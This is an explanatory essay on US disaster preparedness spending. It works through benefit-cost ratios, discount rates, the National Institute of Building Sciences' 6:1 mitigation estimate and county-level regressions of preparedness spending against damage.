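# Why governments underinvest in disaster preparedness despite high measured returns

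## What preparedness, relief and benefit-cost ratios are

Preparedness is all government spending before a disaster to reduce the harm, and relief is spending afterwards to help victims and rebuild. The US federal government spends several times as much on relief as on preparedness, although the measured returns on preparedness are high. The research organisation Pew (2018) cites an average saving of $6 for every federal dollar spent on it. The usual explanation is that voters reward politicians for relief and give them little or no credit for preparedness.

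Much of the debate starts from figures in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which traced federal disaster spending by county from 1985 to 2004. In those years natural disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year to American property and crops. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or nearly $16 on relief for every $1 on preparedness (all in January 2008 prices). Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents for each dollar of relief in the three years before the 1988 election to 1 cent in the three years before the 2004 election, or 5 cents counting a large new flow of firefighting grants, mostly related to terrorism.

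### Where studies draw the line

Mitigation is the part of preparedness that changes buildings, land use or infrastructure so that a hazard does less damage, such as raising a house above flood level. Training firefighters is preparedness but not mitigation. Paying a farmer for crops lost in a drought is relief.

Authors use these terms differently. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, call all spending before a disaster "prevention" and keep "preparedness" for measures such as warning systems and response training. The categories also overlap in practice. Mitigation programmes have traditionally paid to move homes out of a hurricane's path, although the economist Ganderton points out in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Disaster Mitigation* that this is strictly speaking avoidance. The hardest spending to classify is a grant that arrives after one disaster,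 as relief does, but pays for protection against the next. Healy and Malhotra count it as preparedness.

The ratio of relief to preparedness spending depends heavily on what is counted. Healy and Malhotra's ratio of 16 to 1 leaves disaster loans out of relief. Including those loans, about $1.81 billion a year, would raise it to roughly 25 to 1. Ganderton compares only the recovery and mitigation spending of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters, and gets $28 billion against $2.6 billion for 1988 to 2001, or about 11 to 1. USAFacts' *Natural disaster mitigation*, a compilation of government data, shows a much smaller gap: $81 billion of FEMA relief against $37 billion of preparedness and mitigation between 2005 and 2017, or about 2 to 1. The $37 billion includes a broad class of spending on emergency response capacity, which exceeded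 mitigation spending in most years. USAFacts' *How much does FEMA spend on disaster response in the US?* puts mitigation at only 4% of FEMA's disaster funding for 2021 to 2025. That share excludes grants that FEMA handles separately as pre-disaster money, so it overstates the gap.

Gilens and colleagues, surveying earlier work, report that spending on relief is two to fifteen times as high as spending on preparedness. Relief spending is higher under all of these definitions, but the exact multiple depends too heavily on the definition to be reliable.

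Recent totals are far larger than those of the 1990s. Congress's auditor, GAO (2025), counted at least $448 billion in appropriations for disaster assistance over ten years, plus $110 billion in the first half of fiscal 2025. FEMA obligated (legally committed to pay) $51.9 billion for major disasters in fiscal 2025 from its main account, the Disaster Relief Fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026). About $12 billion of that was for lingering costs of the COVID-19 pandemic. The other $39.8 billion was the highest non-pandemic figure since at least 2013, before adjusting for inflation. These obligations are an imperfect measure of relief because the fund also pays for some mitigation and doesn't cover other agencies' disaster programmes, such as the Small Business Administration's loans and the Department of Agriculture's payments to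 farmers.

### Who pays in the United States

FEMA's largest source of mitigation money has historically been the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program, which the president can authorize after declaring a major disaster, usually at a governor's request. States have therefore mostly had to experience a disaster before they could get large sums for mitigation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* (2026), the grant is a percentage, on a sliding scale, of the total federal aid for that disaster, and the state can normally spend it anywhere within its borders and against any type of hazard.

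Other grants are available without a disaster. Federal flood insurance premiums funded all of the Flood Mitigation Assistance programme until fiscal 2022, when Congress added $3.5 billion. Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, or BRIC, began in fiscal 2020 and is funded partly by a set-aside of up to 6% of the estimated federal aid for each major disaster, so even the leading pre-disaster programme grows with spending on past disasters. FEMA made $2.295 billion available through BRIC for fiscal 2022 but had obligated only $359 million of it by January 2026.

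States and localities pay too. According to GAO, the Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster aid, generally requires communities to cover a share of specified costs. Most states do not comprehensively track what they spend beyond that, so the amount is hard to establish. The American ratios above therefore cover only federal spending and exclude what a state spends on preparedness from its own funds, even if it spends generously.

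Relief has a different budget process. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that nearly three-quarters of the money in the Disaster Relief Fund from 1992 to 2021 came from supplemental appropriations, which Congress passes in response to particular large disasters. When the fund still runs low, FEMA delays other work to save money for immediate relief. It did so in August 2023, pushing roughly $8 billion in obligations for long-term recovery and mitigation into the following year.

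FEMA announced the end of BRIC, a preparedness grant program, in April 2025, which halted about $3.6 billion of projects, according to The Inter-Mountain's *FEMA will resume major grant program after yearlong hiatus* (2026). Twenty states sued, and in December 2025 a judge ruled the termination unlawful. As of mid-January 2026, FEMA had approved no new mitigation funding since March 2025, except for projects that members of Congress had requested by name. In March 2026 it opened a $1 billion BRIC round (FEMA, 2026). Lawrence (2026) reported in *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* that by late October the agency was offering another $400 million to reduce flooding and had awarded nearly $900 million in recovery and mitigation grants.

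### How a benefit-cost ratio works

Suppose a homeowner can raise a house above flood level for $100,000. Each year there is a 2% chance of a flood that would do $200,000 of damage to the house as it stands but none if it were raised. The raised house lasts 50 years.

The first step is to calculate the expected annual loss, which is the damage from each possible event multiplied by its yearly probability, summed over all events. Here there is only one event, so the expected loss is 2% of $200,000, or $4,000 a year. CBO's *Expected Costs of Damage From Hurricane Winds and Storm-Related Flooding* applies the same measure nationally and estimates expected losses from those two hazards at $54 billion a year, excluding losses that are hard to price, such as the distress of losing a home.

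Over 50 years the elevation saves an expected $200,000, twice its cost. But the $100,000 goes out today and the savings arrive slowly, so an analyst marks down each future year's saving by a discount rate. At a rate r, a saving of $4,000 that arrives in t years is worth 4,000 / (1 + r)^t now. Adding up all 50 years gives the present value:

4,000 × (1 − (1 + r)^−50) / r

The benefit-cost ratio is this present value divided by the present value of the costs, which here is simply $100,000.

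| Discount rate | Present value of the savings | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $125,700 | 1.26 |
| 3% | $102,900 | 1.03 |
| 7% | $55,200 | 0.55 |

Every row uses the same house, flood risk and construction cost. Elevating the house is a decent investment at a 2% discount rate, roughly breaks even at 3%, and loses almost half the money at 7%. The results differ because higher rates reduce the value of benefits in distant years. A dollar of damage averted in year 50 counts as 37 cents at 2% and about 3 cents at 7%. To reach a ratio of 1 at 7%, the house would need a yearly flood risk of about 3.6%.

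In 2023, a project generally needed a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1 to be eligible for a FEMA grant, with few exceptions, and federal budget guidance set the standard discount rate at 7%, according to *The Cost of Cost-Effectiveness*, a study for FEMA by Miller, Clancy and colleagues (2023). The house in the example would have failed this test. Miller and colleagues concluded that the law did not bind FEMA to 7% and that the agency could have chosen a rate as low as the Treasury's cost of borrowing.

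Economists disagree about the right discount rate, and more data on floods will not settle the disagreement. One argument for a high rate is that public projects displace private investment that would have earned a return. Those who favour a low rate answer that society may care more about its future members than private lenders do. Ganderton reports a survey of 2,160 economists whose average answer was about 4%, with lower rates for longer projects. At a constant 4%, the benefit-cost ratio for the house is 0.86.

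The $4,000 annual benefit is an average, not a sum the owner receives each year. There is about a 36% chance that no flood comes in the 50 years, in which case the owner has spent $100,000 and avoided no damage. If a flood does come, the benefit is the avoided damage, which someone has to estimate by working out what the same flood would have done to the house at its old height. A real analysis would also count the injuries, lost business and disruption avoided. These raise the ratio, but most are harder to value than damage to the house.

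### What underinvestment means

A government underinvests in preparedness if the next dollar spent on it would return more than it costs, and more than it would return in its best alternative use, such as schools, roads or lower taxes. The first condition is the ordinary economic test. *The Economics of Climate Adaptation* (2024) defines a cost-efficient investment as one whose marginal benefit exceeds its marginal cost. The second condition matters because budgets are finite, so a project with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.03 is a poor choice if the money could go to one with a ratio of 2.

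The gap between relief and preparedness spending does not by itself show that governments underinvest in preparedness. Ganderton explains that benefit-cost analysis treats a relief payment largely as a transfer, because the victim gains what the taxpayer loses and only the cost of moving the money is a net loss to society. Relief also works somewhat like insurance. A government that had taken every worthwhile precaution would still pay out a great deal after a bad hurricane, so spending sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness could in principle be right.

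A high average return does not establish it either. Suppose a town has three houses like the one above, each costing $100,000 to raise, and the discount rate is 3%. The house on the riverbank has a 10% chance of flooding each year, the next has a 2% chance, and the one up the hill has a 1% chance. Their benefit-cost ratios are 5.1, 1.03 and 0.51. If the town raises all three, the average return is $2.23 per dollar spent, though the last $100,000 bought only about $51,000 of benefits. Because a sensible town raises the riskiest house first, the average return on its past projects will usually overstate the return on its next one.

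*Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (2025) estimates benefit-cost ratios for protecting New Zealand's electricity grid against solar storms. One option is to install blockers, devices that keep storm-driven currents out of transformers. Depending on the economic method, the estimated ratios were between 16.5 and 34.4 for a limited deployment and between 7.3 and 14.6 for an enhanced one. If the enhanced deployment extends the limited one, the added blockers alone must have a lower ratio than the enhanced deployment as a whole.

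Returns do not always fall as spending rises. In the same study, a plan for switching equipment during a storm cost NZ$250,000 and had a benefit-cost ratio of 54.8 by the most favourable method. Doubling the budget to add a plan for splitting the grid into separate parts raised the ratio to 330 on the same method. The second NZ$250,000 therefore returned about NZ$600 per dollar, far more than the first plan's ratio suggested. An average ratio can understate or overstate the return on further spending, although diminishing returns are the more natural guess once a government has taken the cheap measures.

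Worldwide figures have the same limitation. *The Economics of Climate Adaptation* reports a 2019 World Resources Institute estimate that $1.8 trillion spent on five kinds of protection, from early warning systems to mangroves, could yield more than $7 trillion in net benefits. That is a strong reason to start spending, but it doesn't show the point at which further spending stops being worthwhile, or how governments now divide their money between preparedness and relief.

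Applications for American grants come closer to showing what an additional dollar would achieve. Miller and colleagues report that in fiscal 2021 applicants requested four times the money available from BRIC and three times the money available for flood mitigation grants. Almost every eligible project had to show a ratio of at least 1, so many of the unfunded projects would probably have paid for themselves by FEMA's method. The size of their returns is unclear. A higher ratio gave applicants no advantage, and many BRIC applicants seem to have submitted figures only slightly above 1, perhaps because they stopped counting benefits once they had passed. A town that applies for a federal grant is also asking other taxpayers to cover part of the cost, so its application is weak evidence that the money would do more good there than anywhere else.

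## What loss models say mitigation saves

Most published returns on mitigation come from loss models, which estimate how much damage future storms, floods and earthquakes would do with and without a protective measure. Analysts count the difference as the benefit. The National Institute of Building Sciences used this method to estimate the average saving of $6 per federal dollar in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), a successor to its 2005 study. The report includes its equations and main assumptions, so readers can recompute parts of the result.

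### From storm frequencies to a ratio

An analyst starts with an inventory of the property at risk: where each building stands, what it would cost to replace, and its type of construction. The next input is the hazard, meaning how often each severity of wind, flooding or shaking occurs at that spot. Then comes vulnerability, the share of a building's value that an event of each severity would destroy. Engineers estimate vulnerability twice, once for the building as it stands and once with the measure in place. The expected annual loss (EAL) in each case is

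EAL = V × ∫ y(x) × |dG(x)/dx| dx

Here V is the value at risk, x is the severity of the event, y(x) is the share of V lost at that severity, and G(x) is the average number of events per year that are more severe than x. The team evaluated the integral at a handful of points, which for coastal wind were the speeds that recur on average every 10, 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,700 years.

Take an imaginary school that could fit storm shutters for $40,000. Three sizes of storm are enough to show the arithmetic.

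| Average time between storms this strong | Storms per year in this band | Damage without shutters | Damage with shutters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.08 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 50 years | 0.01 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| 100 years | 0.01 | $400,000 | $150,000 |

Storms at least as strong as the 10-year storm occur 0.10 times a year, and those at least as strong as the 50-year storm occur 0.02 times a year. Storms between the two therefore occur 0.08 times a year, the figure in the first row. The expected loss is $5,800 a year without shutters and $1,700 with them, so the shutters save $4,100 a year on average.

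To get a present value, the team multiplies the annual saving by (1 − e^(−rt)) / r, where r is the discount rate and t is the life of the measure in years. This is the continuous version of the formula for the raised house. At the team's usual 2.2% rate and 75-year life, the multiplier is 36.7, so the shutters' savings are worth about $150,600 and their benefit-cost ratio is 3.8.

The team also counted deaths and injuries as losses and gave them dollar values. It used the US Department of Transportation's value for preventing one expected death, $9.5 million in 2016 prices, along with $53,000 for the mildest class of injury and $90,000 for a case of post-traumatic stress. These values represent what a government should be willing to spend to prevent a casualty among people it cannot identify in advance. Medical bills make up about a tenth of the value of an injury.

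Suppose the shutters also remove a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of one death, which is worth $950 a year. The team does not discount casualties, so it would count the full $950 in each of the 75 years, for a total of $71,250, and the ratio would rise to 5.5. The safety gain is less than a quarter of the property saving in any one year, but it supplies almost a third of the total benefit because the team discounts only the property saving.

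### The 2005 and 2019 studies

The institute's 2005 study, which Congress requested, sampled FEMA mitigation grants from 1993 to 2003 and scaled the results up to the whole program. The team estimated that the grants cost $3.5 billion and produced $14.0 billion in benefits, a benefit-cost ratio of 4:1. The 2019 edition covers 23 years of grants from FEMA, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Economic Development Administration, plus four other strategies.

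| Strategy | Cost | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal mitigation grants, 1993–2016 | $27.4 billion | $157.9 billion | 6:1 |
| Meeting 2018 building codes, per year of new construction | $1.2 billion | $13 billion | 11:1 |
| Building beyond 2015 codes, per year of new construction | $3.6 billion | $15.5 billion | 4:1 |
| Retrofitting private buildings, mostly homes | $520 billion | $2.2 trillion | 4:1 |
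| Retrofitting utilities and transport | $0.6 billion | $2.5 billion | 4:1 |

The first row is the one that bears on federal preparedness spending. The 11:1 ratio for building codes compares new buildings that meet the 2018 model codes with similar buildings designed to the standards of about 1990. Builders and their customers pay most of the extra cost of meeting the newer codes, so the ratio supports regulation more than a larger budget.

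The private retrofits are hypothetical. They combine 15 measures, from strapping down water heaters to buying and demolishing houses on floodplains, and returns differ widely between measures. Raising an existing house from below the 100-year flood level to a foot above it returned about 2:1 over 30 years. For utilities and transport, the team based its estimates on a California program that strengthened highway bridges and on the 12 federal grants that had enough data. The last row therefore summarizes case studies and is not meant to represent the country's infrastructure.

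### Why 4:1 became 6:1

The team compared its new ratios for federal grants with the 2005 ratios for each hazard. The ratio rose from 5:1 to 7:1 for flood grants, from about 4:1 to 5:1 for wind grants, and from 1.5:1 to 2.6:1 for earthquake grants.

The 2005 study probably found a lower ratio for floods because its team began work before Hazus, FEMA's loss-estimation program, had a fully working flood module, and chose approximations that would tend to understate losses. For earthquakes, the new team could put a value on the services a community loses when its fire station or hospital closes, and avoiding that loss made up about a third of the benefit. Without those services, and with the shorter building life assumed in the 2005 study, the earthquake ratio would have been 1.43, almost the same as before.

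The team raised the assumed life of a building from 50 years to 75. This adds 21% to the present value of avoided property damage at a 2.2% discount rate. It adds 50% to undiscounted benefits such as avoided deaths, which grow in proportion to the number of years. A survey of 227 buildings demolished in Minneapolis and St Paul gave some support for the change, since it implied an average age of about 73 at demolition. But mitigation grants mostly pay to alter existing buildings, and a building that is already 40 years old when it gets shutters may stand for only another 35 years.

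The 2019 study also counts some benefits that the earlier one left out, including reductions in post-traumatic stress, insurers' overheads, and search and rescue. The discount rate does not explain the increase, because both teams based it on the cost of borrowing after inflation. In 2019 that was a mortgage rate of 4.31% minus inflation of 2.10%.

Most of the rise from 4:1 to 6:1 seems to come from changes in measurement, so it is not good evidence that mitigation projects got better.

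### What the 6:1 is made of

The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019), a fact sheet on the federal grants, divides the $157.9 billion in benefits by type. Avoided deaths, injuries and trauma account for $68.1 billion, or 43%. Avoided property damage accounts for $58.1 billion, and most of the rest is avoided living expenses for displaced people, business interruption and insurance overheads. Without the casualty benefits, the total is $89.8 billion on $27.4 billion of spending. These figures imply a ratio of about 3.3:1, which the institute does not publish.

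Most of the estimated benefit of wind grants, which paid for tornado safe rooms, community shelters and storm shutters, comes from avoided casualties. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020), a collection of fact sheets, attributes $62 billion of the grants' $70 billion benefit to avoided deaths, injuries and trauma. The other savings total about $8 billion on $13.6 billion of spending, or roughly 60 cents per dollar, calculated from the institute's figures. This does not make the grants a mistake, since safe rooms are meant to keep people alive. But readers who take the claim that mitigation "saves $6" to mean lower repair bills will misunderstand half of the program.

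By contrast, avoided casualties account for only about $5 billion of the $82 billion benefit from flood grants. Even without that $5 billion, the grants return nearly $7 for every $1 spent.

The team equates the $68 billion with preventing about 600 deaths, 1 million nonfatal injuries and 4,000 cases of post-traumatic stress. At the team's values, preventing the deaths is worth $5.7 billion and preventing the trauma cases less than $0.4 billion. The remaining $62 billion or so, nearly 40% of the entire benefit of federal grants, would have to come from preventing nonfatal injuries, at about $62,000 each. That seems high, since the team estimates that perhaps nine in ten of these injuries would not need hospital treatment.

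That breakdown may be wrong. The team appears to have converted dollars into casualties using the mix of deaths and injuries it expects in earthquakes, but most of the safety benefit comes from wind projects, where the team attributes most of the benefit to avoided deaths. It is also hard to believe that avoided deaths make up the entire safety benefit of the wind grants, because they would then number about 6,500, or 87 a year for 75 years. Floods and storms killed only about 100 Americans a year from 2006 to 2010, and the team guesses that a longer-term average including Hurricane Katrina is closer to 200. The safety benefit looks high under either assumption.

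The flood estimate has a different weakness, a tiny sample. The team modelled five buyout projects that cost $9.7 million in total and used them to represent $11.5 billion of flood grants.

| Project | Cost | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan County, Indiana | $2.79 million | $26.67 million | 9.6 |
| Wagoner County, Oklahoma | $1.22 million | $11.73 million | 9.6 |
| Decatur County, Georgia | $0.95 million | $2.20 million | 2.3 |
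| DeKalb County, Georgia | $4.23 million | $6.04 million | 1.4 |
| Polk County, Wisconsin | $0.49 million | $6.18 million | 12.5 |

The simple average of the five ratios is 7.1, with a standard error of 2.0, so the data are consistent with a true average from about 3 to 11. Dividing the total benefit by the total cost gives a lower ratio, 5.5, because the most expensive project had the lowest return. The better choice between the two depends on how the team drew the sample. Using 5.5 for floods would lower the ratio for all federal grants from 5.8 (which the institute rounds to 6) to about 5.1.

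The earthquake estimate is firmer. It comes from 23 projects, and the team is more than 99% confident that the true average exceeds 1. Projects at hospitals, fire stations and electrical substations averaged 4.5, while those at schools averaged 1.7 and those at public administration buildings about 1.

Some omissions make the estimated savings too low. The team put no price on lost heirlooms, dead pets or ruined ecosystems, or on the work parents miss when a damaged school stays closed. It also left out some costs of mitigation, such as the property taxes a town may lose after a buyout and the expense of mowing the empty land.

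### Discount rates and FEMA's test

The institute recalculated its ratios at 3% and 7%, the two rates in federal guidance. The two rows marked "calculated" follow from its totals but do not appear in its report.

| | 2.2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood grants | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Wind grants | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Earthquake grants | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Wildfire grants | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| All federal grants | 6 | 5 | 4 |
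| All federal grants, without casualties (calculated) | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| All federal grants, with casualties discounted (calculated) | 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Meeting 2018 building codes | 11 | 8 or 9 | 5 |
| Building beyond 2015 codes | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The ratio for all federal grants stays high at a 7% discount rate mostly because the team did not discount casualties. It counted the same $68 billion for avoided casualties at every discount rate, and at 7% that is two-thirds of the benefit. If casualties are spread evenly over 75 years and discounted like everything else, the return at 7% is about 1.7:1, so the grants still pay for themselves, but by much less than the reported 4:1.

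The team defends its decision not to discount casualties with a thought experiment. At any positive discount rate, a cup of coffee today would outweigh a million lives far enough in the future, which the team finds morally untenable. But discounting money and not lives would justify putting off shelters indefinitely. If money grows at 2.2% a year and a life saved later counts as much as a life saved now, a government could always save more lives by investing its shelter budget and building more shelters next year. The same reasoning would apply every year after that. Since neither argument is conclusive, there is good reason to show the results both with and without discounting lives.

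For monetary benefits, the team considered using the federal rates as its baseline but decided against it because it judged them inconsistent with engineering economics and with the 2005 study. The 2.2% it chose was still higher than the federal government's own cost of borrowing after inflation, which the team estimated at 0.66%.

The discount rate affects which projects qualify for funding because a FEMA project generally needs a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1. The White House budget office replaced its 7% standard with 3.1% in November 2023. According to FEMA's *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, the budget office revoked that change on April 8, 2025 and restored the 1992 rule, with its 7% rate. *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, reports that the reversal covers mitigation projects FEMA had not awarded by that date. The rate was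 still 7% in April 2026, when the consultancy Tidal Basin (2026) told applicants they would need to show stronger and more immediate benefits.

For a measure that lasts 75 years, raising the discount rate from 3.1% to 7% cuts the present value of a constant annual saving roughly in half. Such a project needs a benefit-cost ratio of about 2 under the 2023 rule to pass under the present one. The reduction is smaller for short-lived measures, so the higher rate favors shutters and pumps over buyouts and sea walls.

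FEMA may have had more freedom here than it used. Its staff told Miller and colleagues in interviews that the agency had been deferring to the budget office on such decisions. The researchers also found that some other federal agencies let applicants submit a second analysis at a different rate if they could justify it, and that most required a formal analysis only for projects above a certain cost.

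### Which projects the averages describe

If FEMA's threshold keeps projects with ratios below 1 from winning grants, it partly explains why the average is as high as 6:1. The wildfire grants suggest that this effect is limited. The team estimated that 15 of the 25 it examined had ratios below 1, mostly by applying results for other houses in the same location. The average was still about 3, because the better projects had very high ratios. Applicants and the institute also calculate ratios differently, so passing FEMA's test does not guarantee a ratio above 1 in the institute's model.

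A threshold of 1 also can't explain an average of 6, especially since FEMA does not pick the projects with the highest returns. Miller and colleagues describe a points system for competitive grants that rewards features such as nature-based designs and well-enforced building codes. Still, the average applies only to the kinds of project that won grants between 1993 and 2016. The National Institute of Building Sciences complained that people had used its 2005 ratio to justify every kind of mitigation, although it applied only to mitigation funded by FEMA grants.

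The averages differ from the return on the next dollar, though people also quote them as if they were the same. For construction beyond the building codes, the 2019 study's team calculated the marginal return by raising the design standard in each place step by step, for instance by lifting a new house another foot, and stopping at the last step that still paid for itself. The average return on all the steps together is 4:1, while the last step returns only a little over $1 per dollar. The team did no such calculation for federal grants, so the 6:1 average is a poor guide to what would happen if Congress doubled the budget.

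It also ran no new sensitivity tests on the grants, on the grounds that its other results had held up and the 2005 findings were similar. In its tests of the other strategies, small changes in the hazard made a large difference. Building coastal homes and businesses to a stricter hurricane standard had a ratio of 5.3, but this fell to 3.5 if design wind speeds were 5 miles per hour lower and rose to 8.0 if they were 5 miles per hour higher. Conditions can vary by that much within a single coastal county.

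In *Does Mitigation Save?*, Shreve and Kelman (2014) reviewed benefit-cost studies of disaster risk reduction from around the world, without limiting them to particular hazards. Many of the studies found that the measures paid for themselves. But the reviewers found that the studies included too few sensitivity analyses, gave little attention to climate change or how long the benefits would last, and hardly considered whether the measures might do harm. They concluded that each ratio depends heavily on its context. Their review supports the claim that mitigation often pays, but gives no reason to expect 6:1 or any other particular ratio elsewhere.

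### Who paid for the estimates

The study's funders had an interest in its results. FEMA and HUD, whose grants the team evaluated, were among the lead funders, and Insurance Journal's *Federal Disaster Mitigation Saves $6 for Every $1 Spent* (2018) reported that career staff at the funding agencies helped work on the study and review its findings. Other sponsors included the International Code Council, which publishes the model codes with the estimated 11:1 return, and the Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety, which runs the hurricane standard with an estimated return of about 5:1.

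The institute responds that sponsors supplied data and expertise but did not control the results, and that 24 independent experts reviewed the work. Not every finding was favorable. PreventionWeb reported that the team judged prescribed burning on land that drains into reservoirs unlikely to be cost-effective. The published method is a better safeguard than the institute's assurances or the unfavorable finding, because a skeptic can leave out casualties or change the discount rate and see how the results change.

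*Potential Cost Savings from the Pre-Disaster Mitigation Program* (2007), by the Congressional Budget Office, estimated that projects under one FEMA program reduced future losses by about $3 for each federal or local dollar spent. The office was not one of the sponsors and had no grants to defend. Its estimate is half the institute's headline figure, but still well above cost.

### Savings to society and savings to the treasury

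The 6:1 ratio includes benefits to everyone, such as homeowners who avoid repairs, workers who avoid injury, and businesses that stay open. Only a small part of these benefits reaches the federal budget. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimates that all the mitigation it studied saves the treasury about $920 million a year, of which about $760 million is due to federal grants.

Discounted at 2.2%, $760 million a year for 75 years has a present value of about $28 billion, and the grants cost $27.4 billion. By this rough calculation, the federal government about breaks even while society gains six times the cost. At a 7% discount rate, the treasury would recover only about 40 cents per dollar. The federal return is higher if states and localities paid part of the $27.4 billion.

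Even break-even may be optimistic. The team estimated that mitigation reduces the annual cost of disasters by 8.6%, and assumed that most kinds of federal disaster spending would fall by the same percentage. But much of that reduction comes from avoided deaths and injuries, which have little effect on what FEMA pays to rebuild a road. The team also calculated the 8.6% using an annual disaster cost of $58 billion, the average for 2011, 2014 and 2016. The institute's fact sheets give average losses of $100 billion a year, which would lower the estimated savings by about 40%.

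A budget official who looks only at federal accounts would therefore see little financial reason to expand the grants, however large the gain to the public. That could keep preparedness spending low even if voters rewarded it.

### The 13:1 figure

Campaigners and news reports now often cite a higher number, $13 saved for every $1 spent. It comes from *The Preparedness Payoff* (2024), a study by the US Chamber of Commerce and the insurer Allstate. About $6 of the $13 is avoided damage and clean-up costs, and the other $7 is avoided harm to the local economy, such as lost output, jobs and income.

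The first part equals the institute's average for federal grants. That average already includes some business interruption, so adding a separate $7 for economic harm risks counting some losses twice. The Chamber's researchers also modelled what happens to a community after a particular disaster strikes. A benefit-cost ratio, like the one for the school's shutters, has to account for the years without a disaster, and doing so can greatly lower the return.

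The National Institute of Building Sciences reports an unrelated 13:1 ratio for the average return on retrofitting private buildings against earthquakes. That work would cost $25 billion and avoid an estimated $330 billion of losses.

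## What damage records show about preparedness spending

Researchers can use records of past disasters to check whether damage fell where governments had spent money on preparedness. Unlike loss models, which predict how much damage a measure should prevent, this approach doesn't depend on engineers' assumptions about how well a levee or a storm shutter performs. It does need a good comparison, because nobody can observe what a protected county would have lost without its protection. Researchers have to estimate that loss from other counties, years or houses.

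### Spending and damage in American counties

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Healy and Malhotra, who wanted to know whether the preparedness spending that voters ignored had been worth having. They matched federal spending in each US county with SHELDUS, a national database of disaster losses, and tested whether counties that received more preparedness money over two election cycles suffered less damage in the next one. The damage figures cover the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections, in about 3,100 counties. Leaving out the controls, the result is

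ln(D + 1) = −0.105 × ln(P + 1)

D is property and crop damage per person in the current cycle, and P is preparedness spending per person over the previous two cycles. The logarithms keep a few very large values from dominating the estimate, and adding 1 keeps counties with no spending in the sample.

The controls include fixed effects for counties and years. The county effects remove constant differences between places, so Florida's permanently high hurricane risk doesn't make its preparedness spending look useless. The year effects remove shocks common to all counties, such as a quiet year nationwide, which would otherwise make everyone's spending look effective.

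Healy and Malhotra also controlled for earlier relief and earlier damage. Preparedness money tends to go to places that have recently had a disaster, and a county will probably have a milder few years after an exceptional flood, whatever it spends. The coefficient on preparedness spending was −0.134 without these two controls and −0.105 (standard error 0.042) with them and a separate control for spending on emergency response. Part of the apparent benefit was therefore only the return to normal after a bad year. Relief had no significant effect on later damage.

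### From the coefficient to $15

A coefficient of −0.105 means roughly that 1% more preparedness spending is associated with 0.105% less damage. National damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and 0.105% of that is $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% more would cost $6.7 million. Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in one election cycle.

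Protection lasts longer than one cycle. Healy and Malhotra assumed that it wears out at 6% a year and that money earns 4% interest. Over four years those rates compound to 26% and 17%, so they divided the saving by 1.26 × 1.17, or about 1.47, for each cycle that passes. This makes the $7.37 worth about $5.00 after one cycle, $3.40 after two and $2.30 after three. The sum over all future cycles is

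7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

Both figures have wide margins of error because the standard error is large. The low and high columns below show a rough 95% range, calculated from the published coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| | Low | Estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in damage from 1% more spending | 0.023% | 0.105% | 0.187% |
| Saving per dollar in one cycle | $1.60 | $7.37 | $13 |
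| Saving per dollar over time | $3 | $15 | $27 |

Even the low estimate of benefits exceeds the cost, but the range is too wide to confirm any particular ratio from the loss models. With casualties excluded, as they are here, the return on federal grants in those models is about 3.3:1, which is near the bottom of the range.

### Why the $15 is fragile

The conversion into dollars probably overstates the saving. It applies the 0.105% reduction to all the damage in the country, but only 35% of the county-election observations had any preparedness spending, and a 1% increase changes nothing where spending is zero. If the counties that received money suffered half of the national damage, the saving per dollar in one cycle would be about $3.70. Adding 1 to spending before taking the logarithm also makes the effect of a 1% increase smaller in counties that spend very little per head.

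Because the formula uses logarithms, it also assumes diminishing returns. In a county with $150 of damage per head, raising preparedness spending from zero to $1 per head would cut the damage by about 7%, or $10.50, while raising it from $10 to $11 would cut it by 0.9%, or about $1.40. Healy and Malhotra caution that their estimate is an average and that the best project the government now ignores would return somewhat less than that.

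A few disasters also have a large influence on the dollar figure. The regression gives a rural county hit by thunderstorms the same weight as Los Angeles County. The national total, by contrast, depends heavily on a handful of catastrophes, and it ranged from $32.4 billion in the 2004 cycle to $61.8 billion in the 1996 cycle. The $7.37 is right only if preparedness reduces catastrophic damage by the same percentage as ordinary damage. (The article's entry for damage per head in 1996 appears to be a misprint, since it conflicts with the total in a footnote. The $7.37 uses the total.)

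The most serious problem is that governments don't hand out preparedness money at random. Fixed effects remove only the differences between counties that stay constant. A county that hires an energetic emergency manager may win more grants and also inspect its buildings more strictly, so the estimated effect of the grants would include the benefit of the inspections. The estimate could instead be too low if a fast-growing county applies for flood money because it is building on a floodplain. County totals can't show which bias is more common.

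The estimate leaves out deaths and injuries, so it understates the full benefit of preparedness. Given these problems, there is reasonable evidence that the spending reduced damage but weak evidence that it returned $15 per dollar.

### FEMA spending and hurricanes

The effect is larger for hurricanes alone. *The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses* (Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber, 2017) estimates that a 1% increase in annual FEMA spending on mitigation, planning and warnings reduced property losses by 0.21%, while a 1% increase in recovery and clean-up spending reduced them by 0.12%. Where the recovery budget is larger, a 1% increase in it costs more, so mitigation's advantage per dollar is even larger.

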